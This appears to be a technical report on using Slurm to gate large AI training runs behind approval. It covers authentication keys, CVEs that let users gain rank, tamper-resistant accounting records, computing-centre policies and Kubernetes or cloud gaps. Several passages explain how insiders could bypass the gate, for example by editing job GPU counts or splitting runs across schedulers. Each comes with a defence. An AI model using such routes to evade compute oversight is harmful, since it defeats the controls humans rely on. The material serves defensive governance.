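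Sites can replace keys more easily with `auth/slurm` than with MUNGE. Since version 24.05, `auth/slurm` has accepted a file with several keys and expiry dates, and administrators can change keys by running `scontrol reconfigure`. MUNGE sites cannot safely change keys while the cluster is running. Moving to `auth/slurm` would help, but SchedMD instructs sites to let all running jobs finish and stop every Slurm service first. With approved jobs capped at 48 hours and everyday jobs at four days, the cluster would be empty within four days, but a single 30-day job could delay the change for a month.

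### Three published flaws

Between May 2025 and September 2026, developers announced three security flaws that affect the boundaries described above. Each has a public identifier called a CVE number.

CVE-2025-43904 was a mistake in the accounting system's permission checks that allowed a coordinator to promote a user to administrator. Wickberg (2025) announced the fix on 7 May, two weeks after SchedMD told its support customers. Versions 23.11.11, 24.05.8 and 24.11.5 include the fix. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-43904* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 4.2 out of 10, or medium.

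Some sites have many coordinators. BYU Office of Research Computing's *Slurm Account Coordinator* describes a cluster where every faculty member is a coordinator for their research group. Sites give the role to so many people because it should only affect one account. When Feinstein (2023), in *How to elevate a user for restricted semi-admin permissions*, asked how to let one user manage a group's jobs, SchedMD's engineer recommended making that user a coordinator because the role gives no special privileges outside the account. The flaw made this untrue on unpatched systems.

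**CVE-2026-25506** was a flaw in munged, not in Slurm, but an attacker who exploited it could obtain the shared key. Wickberg told sites to treat it as a local-root exploit, which lets someone with an ordinary login, such as an employee who can submit jobs, take full control of a machine.

Wickberg urged sites to install the fixed MUNGE packages from their Linux distributions and restart munged on every node. They didn't need to rebuild Slurm. The flaw did not affect sites using `auth/slurm`, but he advised against switching to it as a quick fix, because a site can't safely change authentication methods while jobs are running.

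He also advised against replacing the key if a site had patched promptly. That makes sense for a site worried about outside attackers, since replacing the key means stopping the cluster. A company that relies on the key to restrain its own staff has more reason to replace it, because its staff could have used the flaw before the patch. The company could replace the key during the next planned maintenance.

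**CVE-2026-65140** allowed an operator to alter administrators' accounts through the accounting database. Versions 25.05.9, 25.11.8 and 26.05.4 fix this. Wickberg announced them in September 2026, after SchedMD informed support customers on 19 August. Neither that announcement nor Debian's *CVE-2026-65140* page includes a severity score.

According to SchedMD's description of the operator role, last updated in 2020, operators can modify any user in the database. Read literally, that includes administrators, so a site could easily have missed that being able to modify them was a flaw. The flaw affects the approval procedure because `gate` is an operator. On an unpatched cluster, someone who took over the service might be able to change an administrator's account as well as release jobs. After upgrading, the company should create a test administrator and confirm that `gate` can't modify it.

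The same releases fixed seven other numbered flaws, including a file-copying feature that could skip a credential check and unsafe values in accounting database queries.

### Why these flaws matter more for approval

On a shared research cluster, operators and coordinators are colleagues who help run the machine. If a professor gained administrator rights through a flaw, the likely harm would be their group's jobs jumping the queue. Other users would probably notice and complain, and an administrator could reverse the change.

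An approval rule works only if the people who can release a run outrank the person who requests it. A flaw that lets a coordinator become an administrator removes that difference in rank. The new administrator can approve their own run and then edit its record, and no GPU shortage would alert other users.

Severity scores don't measure whether a flaw undermines a company's approval rule, as this one does. Ubuntu's score of 4.2 includes a low rating for integrity, meaning how far an attacker could change data they shouldn't. A company that patches the highest-scoring flaws first could leave this one open for months. It should treat any flaw that lets someone gain a higher rank in Slurm as urgent.

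Even an imperfect boundary between ranks is useful. An employee who raises their own limit can call it routine work or a misunderstanding, but not if they had to exploit a published flaw to do it. Many people who would bend a rule would not go that far.

### The accounting record as evidence

If someone gets around the approval rule, the company needs a reliable record of what ran. The accounting database records each job's user, account, resources and times, and its transaction log shows who changed limits or access. Placing or lifting a hold with `scontrol` changes a job in slurmctld rather than an object in the database, so the company should also keep slurmctld's log.

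Since version 25.11, Slurm has let administrators change the resources recorded for a finished job. SchedMD gives a reasonable purpose, adding energy use that Slurm couldn't measure itself, but the same feature can change the number of GPUs. Changing a 48-hour job's record from 2,048 GPUs to 512 would reduce its recorded GPU-hours from 98,304 to 24,576, and the job would appear to fall within both thresholds.

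SchedMD warns that the original value is lost. Its manual page also omits this field from the list of fields that can change after a job ends, so the company should test what its version of Slurm allows and whether the transaction log records the change.

An administrator can change these values only after the job ends. A daily comparison that includes running jobs would therefore include every 48-hour job at least once with its real GPU count. The company should store each day's results outside the cluster.

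Sometimes a job finishes but slurmdbd never records its end. When an operator repairs such a record, Slurm sets the end time to the latest of the job's submission, eligibility and start times. For a job that ran, that is normally the start time, so the repaired record shows no running time. If this happened to a 2,048-GPU job that had run for 20 days, 983,040 GPU-hours would disappear from the record, even though the operator had done nothing wrong. The company should correct its own total for the run using another source.

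Sites can set slurmdbd to delete old job and transaction records, and by default it doesn't archive them first. Administrators can also start a purge with `sacctmgr archive` or load a file that replaces a cluster's accounts and limits. Version 25.11 added `DisableArchiveCommands`, which makes slurmdbd refuse both commands. The company should turn it on and keep transaction records for at least as long as it keeps its approvals.

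Users can also edit some fields themselves. According to the current manual, a job can carry a document of up to 1 MiB in a field called `KV`. The job's owner can replace this document after the job ends, so the field is a poor place to store an approval.

### Copies outside the cluster

The best protection for the record is a copy that the cluster's administrators can't change. Slurmctld can provide one by sending Kafka messages when a job starts and ends. The start message is particularly valuable because it leaves the cluster before anybody can edit the finished job's record. A different team should run the Kafka server and save the messages in append-only storage.

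The outside system can then compare its copy with the accounting database every week, matching jobs by SLUID and checking GPUs, start times and end times. It should also store each user's numeric ID, because `sacctmgr` can rename users. Any difference comes from either a fault or an edit, and someone should find out which.

Commercial services are starting to offer similar logging. AWS (2026) added scheduler audit logs to its managed Slurm service with version 25.11, and the service can now send slurmdbd and slurmrestd logs to separate storage. A company that uses the service should store those logs in an AWS account that its cluster administrators don't control.

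Sending logs to an outside system has two weaknesses. An administrator can turn off the messages or reduce the detail in slurmctld's log, so the receiving system should raise an alarm when the stream stops or shrinks. Someone with root access on the controller could also make slurmctld send false messages, although they couldn't change those already stored outside.

A measurement that doesn't come from Slurm can reveal this. At 700 watts per GPU, the planned run's GPUs alone would draw about 1.4 megawatts. If the data center's power readings show a quarter of the cluster under heavy load while Slurm reports those nodes as idle, somebody should investigate. The same comparison would reveal a large program started without Slurm.

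### Few administrators, separate machines and prompt patches

The company should keep the number of operators and administrators small, and none of them should submit large runs. These commands list everybody with a special rank:

```
sacctmgr list user format=User,AdminLevel
sacctmgr list account WithCoord format=Account,Coordinators
```

Because operators can appoint others without asking an administrator, an outside program can compare the current operators and administrators with an approved list each day. The company should also run this comparison after patching any flaw that let users gain a higher rank, since the patch stops new promotions but doesn't undo earlier ones. Anyone promoted through the flaw keeps the rank until an administrator removes it. The transaction log may show when the promotion happened.

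The controller, the accounting database and the approval service should run on separate machines, and no single person should have root on all three. The team that runs the cluster needs root on the controller to fix faults, but it doesn't need access to the approval service or the stored logs. Researchers should not have root on any machine that holds the shared key.

Patching quickly is hard because fixes reach sites at different times. SchedMD's support customers hear about a flaw first, while sites that install Slurm from a Linux distribution may wait much longer for a fix. Debian lists its bookworm release as still vulnerable to CVE-2026-65140, and Ubuntu 25.04 reached end of life without a fix for CVE-2025-43904. So the company should follow SchedMD's announcements directly and be ready to build its own packages.

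A security update can also change how Slurm behaves. Version 25.11.8 fixes CVE-2026-65140, and its changelog also describes the new treatment of reservations with both the `FLEX` and `MAGNETIC` flags. After each update, the company should repeat its small tests of the hold, the lock and the start check before it releases any more large jobs.

According to Jacobsen, SchedMD supports each major version for 18 months and publishes security fixes for all supported versions. Support for 25.05 should therefore end in November 2026, when 26.11 is due. A draft in SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 26.05* lists 25.05 among the versions that can upgrade directly to 26.11. Newer security releases may have replaced the September versions, so a company setting up these controls should install the latest one for its major version.

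## Where these controls are in use: computing centres and AI developers

Many supercomputing centres already require users to get permission before running a very large job, and they publish their rules. AI developers publish far less about their clusters, so the centres are the best place to see these Slurm features in use. The centres mostly use them to keep queues moving, however, not to restrain insiders.

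### Computing centres that gate their largest jobs

LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, caps everyday jobs and opens the whole machine on request. Frontera, a supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), and a cluster at Mississippi State University have similar rules. This table combines LUMI's *Slurm partitions* and LUMI's *Full machine runs* with TACC's *Running Jobs* and Mississippi State University's *QoS Levels and Limits*:

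| | LUMI's GPU nodes | Frontera | Mississippi State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest everyday job | 1,024 nodes for 2 days | 512 nodes for 2 days | 10 nodes for 2 days |
| Where larger jobs run | partition `fmr-g`: 2,916 nodes for up to 6 hours | partition `large`: 513 to 2,048 nodes for 2 days | QOS `special`: any number of nodes for 8 hours; QOS `priority`: no limit on nodes or time |
| What the user submits | a description of at most one page | a support ticket with evidence that the job is ready | a request |
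| Who decides | LUMI's staff | TACC's staff | an approver the university doesn't name |
| What the user receives | a reservation | access to the partition | access to the QOS |

The node counts aren't comparable, since Frontera's nodes in these partitions have 56 processor cores each and no GPUs. TACC expected Frontera to close after about 31 May 2026 (TACC, *Regarding LRAC Opportunities*), so its rules may no longer apply. Frontera's successor, Horizon, opened to early users on 17 November with 4,000 GPUs, about half as many as the example cluster (TACC, *Horizon User Guide*, 2026).

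TACC and LUMI both want proof that a large job will use the machine well. TACC usually asks for scaling results, which measure how much faster a program runs on more nodes. LUMI asks who will run the job, which code they will use and what they hope to achieve. For a scaling run, the team must already have run the code once at the everyday limit. LUMI says the application is meant to show that the team is ready to use its slot. Neither centre asks applicants to show that the program is safe to run, which is what a company approving a powerful model would care about.

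LUMI normally limits each job to about a third of the machine. It explained in a training session that to start a larger job, Slurm has to keep nodes idle until enough are free, which makes everybody wait too long (LUMI, 2025). Full-machine runs therefore take place on the last Sunday of the month, in a slot of at most six hours.

A cap chosen for that reason does little to limit total computing. A full-machine run on LUMI can use 17,496 node-hours (2,916 nodes × 6 hours). An everyday job at the limit can use 49,152 (1,024 nodes × 48 hours), nearly three times as many, without an application. The example company avoids this gap with a GPU-hour threshold as well as a GPU-count threshold.

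Frontera's limits also let a user hold many nodes without approval by splitting them among several jobs. A user can hold 1,024 nodes in the `normal` partition by running two jobs of the maximum size. The `flex` partition, which charges a lower rate, allows 15 running jobs of 128 nodes each. That gives a user 1,920 nodes, almost as many as the largest approved job, though Slurm may cancel the `flex` jobs after an hour if others are waiting.

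Other TACC settings resemble the company's job-submit script. Frontera users must state the number of nodes, the number of tasks and the time limit, and they cannot use job arrays. TACC has its own tool for running many small tasks inside one job. A large research centre can evidently work under rules like these, which may give some reassurance to a company worried that its own script is too strict.

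Mississippi State's debugging tier allows jobs on up to 500 nodes, 50 times the everyday limit, for 30 minutes, and the university doesn't mark it as needing approval. That suits a quick test at full scale. But a training program that saves its progress could run on a tier like this in half-hour pieces, so the company should give any debugging tier a small GPU budget.

### What the centres' grants cover

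LUMI's arrangement is the closest of the three to approving a single run. It covers named people, a described program and one date, and the reservation ends automatically. The team must also send a short summary afterwards. By contrast, access to Frontera's `large` partition applies to a user's later jobs too, unless staff remove it.

Even LUMI's procedure relies on trust once the slot begins. The team itself writes the summary of what it ran. LUMI doesn't provide user support on the day, and its instructions don't mention comparing the program on the nodes with the one in the application. A centre has little reason to check, because a team that ran something else would mostly be wasting its own allocation, which LUMI bills as usual.

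Other centres publish fewer details about exceptions:

- CESGA, a supercomputing centre in Galicia, Spain, caps its `short`, `medium` and `long` QOS tiers at 2,048 processor cores per job. A tier called `special` allows 16,384, but CESGA doesn't explain who may use it.
- At Jülich in Germany, the `batch` partition of the JUWELS supercomputer allowed 1,024 nodes per job. A partition called `large` covered all 2,485 nodes and opened only on special occasions, according to VI-HPS's *JUWELS* (2021).
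- The German climate computing centre tells users who want more nodes per job to write in and ask, according to DKRZ's *Partitions and Limits*.

CESGA also assigns each job's QOS automatically from the resources the job requests, and tells users not to name one except in very special cases. The company's job-submit script could do the same by putting every job over 512 GPUs into `large`. Ana wouldn't have to remember the option, and slurmctld would still refuse the job if she had no access to the tier.

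The University of Luxembourg's computing service, ULHPC, sets `DenyOnLimit` on six of its seven quality-of-service tiers, so an oversized job gets an error instead of waiting for a decision. Its documentation doesn't describe a way to request an exception, and it gives conflicting values for some limits. A summary table allows 50 running jobs per user in `normal` and 2 in `low`, but the output of Slurm's command below it shows 100 and 4. Because documentation can differ from the limits in force, an auditor should read them from slurmctld instead of from a policy page.

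### A centre that rewards large jobs

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California has the opposite policy. On its Perlmutter supercomputer, the `regular` QOS has no limit on nodes, and GPU jobs on 128 or more nodes are charged at half the usual rate, according to NERSC's *QOSes and Charges*. Perlmutter's GPU nodes have four GPUs each, so the discount starts at 512 GPUs, almost exactly the size at which the example company starts to require approval. Many research centres exist to run jobs that are too large for other systems, and their Slurm settings encourage those jobs.

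NERSC also has a QOS called `overrun` for projects that have used up their allocation. It doesn't charge for these jobs or limit their node count, but they have very low priority, and Slurm can interrupt them after two hours. This is a sensible way to fill idle machines, but a company that copied it would make its GPU-hour budgets ineffective, because a team could continue an approved run after the budget ran out. A company that wants such a tier should cap it at a few nodes per user.

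NERSC controls access to reservations. Users submit a form at least a week ahead, and administrators then give access to named users or projects, according to NERSC's *Reservations*. NERSC doesn't want people to use reservations to speed up production runs, which rules out something like a month of training. It charges for the whole reserved period even if the nodes sit idle, which gives teams a reason to ask for less.

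Inside a NERSC reservation, the usual time limit doesn't apply and Slurm essentially ignores the QOS that the user names, so a site can let a reservation replace its other limits. On the example cluster, the `large` QOS is supposed to cap Ana's job even inside a reservation. The company should test that it does, using a small job that breaks the QOS's limits.

NERSC users can also move a waiting job into a reservation themselves with `scontrol update`. This is harmless when approval consists of granting the reservation. If the approver examined a particular job, however, the move changes that job after approval, and the lock in the company's `slurm_job_modify` blocks it.

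### From an approval to a Slurm setting

After a request is approved, a person or program has to make the change in Slurm. DESY, a physics laboratory in Hamburg, has a web service for part of this work. According to DESY's *slurm reservations*, staff list the accounts that can create Slurm reservations through a web page. Staff can set this permission separately for each partition and cap the number of nodes that reservations hold in a partition at any one time.

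Setting the cap at 512 reserved nodes for the `approved` partition would help the company by keeping half of the cluster open for everyday work, however many runs Maya approved. But the list authorises people rather than individual runs, so the company would also need a rule that whoever creates a reservation can't be a member of the team that will use it.

A reservation is only one of the settings that an approval could produce. The tool could also create an association, which would give a person access to an account and a QOS for one run. When Maya approves run 0147, the tool would first create the `run-0147` QOS with its limits, then add Ana to the `runs` account:

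```
sacctmgr -i add user name=ana account=runs qos=run-0147
```

The `-i` option skips the confirmation prompt, which a program can't easily answer. When the approval ends, the tool removes the association:

```
sacctmgr -i delete user where name=ana account=runs
```

Ana keeps her association with the `language` account, so her everyday jobs continue. `sacctmgr` rejects the deletion if she still has active jobs under `runs`, so the tool has to cancel them first. Cancelling is right for an expired approval but wasteful if the run is two days from finishing, so the tool should warn the team beforehand and give Maya a chance to extend the approval.

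Once a day, the tool should also compare the associations in Slurm with the approvals on file. An association without an approval means somebody added it by hand or an earlier deletion failed. This comparison is the tool's main advantage over typing the commands, because people who grant access by hand have nothing to compare it with.

### Which AI developers use Slurm

In April 2026, Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters that Meta, Anthropic and the French company Mistral use Slurm for some tasks, including parts of AI training. None of the three companies responded to the reporters' requests for comment. A spokesperson told the reporters that OpenAI uses another method, based on technology that Google developed. That description fits Kubernetes, which began at Google, but the article doesn't name it.

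The qualifier "some specific tasks" is important because Meta scheduled its Llama 3 training jobs with its own scheduler, MAST, according to its report on the model. A company can therefore use Slurm every day and still train its largest model with another scheduler.

NVIDIA, whose GPUs many of these clusters use, announced in December 2025 that it had acquired SchedMD, Slurm's main developer. It promised to keep Slurm open-source and vendor-neutral and to continue supporting SchedMD's hundreds of customers. It also said that Slurm schedules jobs on more than half of the world's top 100 supercomputers and that foundation model developers use it to manage training.

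Five people told Cherney and Nellis that some engineers and executives fear NVIDIA will favour its own products, for example by supporting its new chips in Slurm before those of its rival AMD. They pointed to Bright Computing, which NVIDIA bought in 2022, and said its software still works with other companies' chips but performs worse on them unless users do additional work. NVIDIA rejected this. Several other experts had no immediate concern, and some users hoped that NVIDIA's money would speed up long-awaited improvements.

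The acquisition does not weaken Slurm's existing controls, and none of these worries is about approval. A company with mixed hardware has more reason to pay attention, because its caps depend on Slurm counting every make of GPU correctly. Anyone can maintain their own version of the source code, though Cherney and Nellis note that this takes effort.

The new owner matters more for features that Slurm lacks, such as a hold that needs two people to release it. According to Jacobsen, SchedMD designs major projects with key customers and accepts code from outsiders, so a large AI developer could ask for a two-person hold or write one. Jacobsen's short list of ideas for version 26.11 didn't include this feature.

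### Slurm inside Kubernetes

Some companies run Kubernetes for most of their services and want Slurm for training. SchedMD's Slinky toolkit combines these systems, and its two main parts affect an approval rule very differently.

The Slurm Operator runs a whole Slurm cluster inside Kubernetes. Each compute node becomes a pod, the basic unit that Kubernetes runs, with slurmd inside it. Users log in and submit jobs with `sbatch` as usual. Jacobsen explained that Kubernetes doesn't schedule or manage their jobs, so the submit script, the limits and the holds should work as before.

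If slurmctld runs in a Kubernetes pod, anyone who can change that pod may be able to replace slurmctld's configuration or the job-submit script, even without administrator rights in Slurm. The company should therefore count its Kubernetes administrators among the people with root on the controller, and limit their number just as strictly.

The Slurm Bridge works the other way round, with Slurm choosing machines for work that Kubernetes launches. SchedMD calls such a request an external job. It has no environment as well as no batch script, so most of the evidence an approver would want isn't there:

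| Check | Operator | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the request | the submit script and the limits see it | the submit script and the limits should see it |
| Batch script | slurmctld stores it | there is none |
| Environment variables | slurmctld stores them for batch jobs | there are none |
| Program that starts the work | slurmd | Kubernetes |
| Program check in the node prolog | works as on an ordinary cluster | impossible on nodes without slurmd |

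The last row follows from the bridge's support for "external nodes", which don't run slurmd. Slurm can control who gets these nodes but has no program running on them to inspect anything.

The company's submit script refuses large requests of this kind. To allow them, the company has to check the program in Kubernetes, which can run a site's own code on each new request, much like a job-submit plugin. This check is easier than in Slurm in one respect, because Kubernetes programs are packaged in container images and a request can identify an image by a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents. The approver can approve that fingerprint, and Kubernetes can refuse any other. Settings and data that the program loads from elsewhere still need a separate check.

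Two small tests are worth doing before anyone relies on the bridge. The first is to check which user and account its jobs carry in Slurm. If they all arrive under one service's name, per-user limits stop working, and the approval service can't check whether the submitter and the approver are the same person. The second is to cancel an external job and confirm that its pods stop. If they don't, training could continue after the company withdraws its approval in Slurm.

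### A gate covers one scheduler

slurmctld can refuse only the requests that reach it. Suppose the company also rents 2,048 GPUs in the cloud and manages them with Kubernetes alone. Ana could move the planned run there without touching a single limit, hold or plugin described so far. She wouldn't even have to deceive anybody, if the rule exists only in Slurm's configuration and nobody has told her that it applies elsewhere.

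Splitting a run between clusters is harder to notice. A team could use 40,000 GPU-hours on the example cluster and another 40,000 on the rented one. Each half is under the 50,000 threshold, and each scheduler's records look normal. So the company has to keep the running total in the approval service, and every scheduler has to report its usage there.

The same problem can arise inside one building. On a cluster that Slurm and Kubernetes share, Kubernetes can run several schedulers, and a pod's specification can name which one to use. A pod that names a scheduler other than the bridge could get GPUs without going through Slurm. The company should have Kubernetes reject GPU requests that name any scheduler other than the bridge. Administrators also take machines out of Slurm for repairs or lend them to another project. If they remove 256 of the 1,024 nodes, the gate covers only the remaining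 768, and the 256 removed are enough for the planned run.

A company can keep an inventory of every GPU it owns or rents, based on purchase records and cloud invoices. For each group of GPUs, the inventory should list the scheduler that controls it and whether that scheduler enforces approval. Any group without an approval gate needs one unless it is too small to matter. The company should also restrict who can open a cloud account or raise its GPU quota, since either can add GPUs that aren't in the inventory.

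### Renting a Slurm cluster

A company that rents a managed Slurm cluster may be able to set its own job-approval rules without controlling the program that enforces them. TensorWave, for example, runs slurmctld itself and reads the customer's `job_submit.lua` from `/mnt/customer`. After editing the file, the customer has to run `scontrol reconfigure` for the change to take effect.

TensorWave warns that if a script fails to load, it may do nothing when users submit jobs, and the last working version may not stay in force. Every request would then pass unchecked. The error may be recorded in a log file in the script's directory, but somebody has to look for it, so running a test job after each change is especially important here.

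The controller also can't read the users' shared `/home` directory, so a job-submit script can't fingerprint a training program stored there. The company has to do that check on the compute nodes.

TensorWave's sample script accepts a job only if its GPUs-per-node field is exactly `gres/gpu:8`. This test is crude, but it errs toward refusing jobs. A request for `--gpus=2048` leaves that field blank, so the script refuses it instead of counting it as zero GPUs. The sample applies the same test to changes to existing jobs, where any field that isn't changing is blank, so it would also refuse a user who was only shortening a job's time limit. It might also refuse the approval service's holds and releases. A customer who starts from the sample should rewrite the function that checks changes before adding approvals.

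Renting also adds people who can lift the limits. The provider's engineers don't work for the customer, but they can presumably reach slurmctld and its accounting database. Renting may still help against the customer's own insiders if only the provider can change the controller's configuration. For that to work, the contract should require the provider to accept change requests only from two named people, and the customer should keep its own copy of the job records.

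### What developers have said about approving runs

As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have said publicly that its scheduler enforces approval of training runs, whether that scheduler is Slurm, Kubernetes or an in-house system. Cherney and Nellis established that three well-known developers use Slurm, but not how they configure it. In its announcement, NVIDIA mentions policy management among Slurm's strengths but does not connect it to approval.

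This lack of published information is weak evidence either way. LUMI and TACC publish their limits because outside researchers need them to plan their work. Only a company's own staff use its cluster, and publishing its settings would help anyone trying to get around them. Some developers may well have a gate like the example company's, while others may rely on a manager's agreement and a shared calendar, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

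A developer could explain whether and how it uses these controls without revealing anything sensitive. It could state the size at which a run needs approval, whether the scheduler or only a written policy stops unapproved runs, what share of its GPUs the rule covers, and whether the people who can override it also submit large runs. An outside auditor could then test the scheduler's enforcement in an afternoon by having an ordinary employee submit an unapproved job just over the threshold and checking whether it starts.
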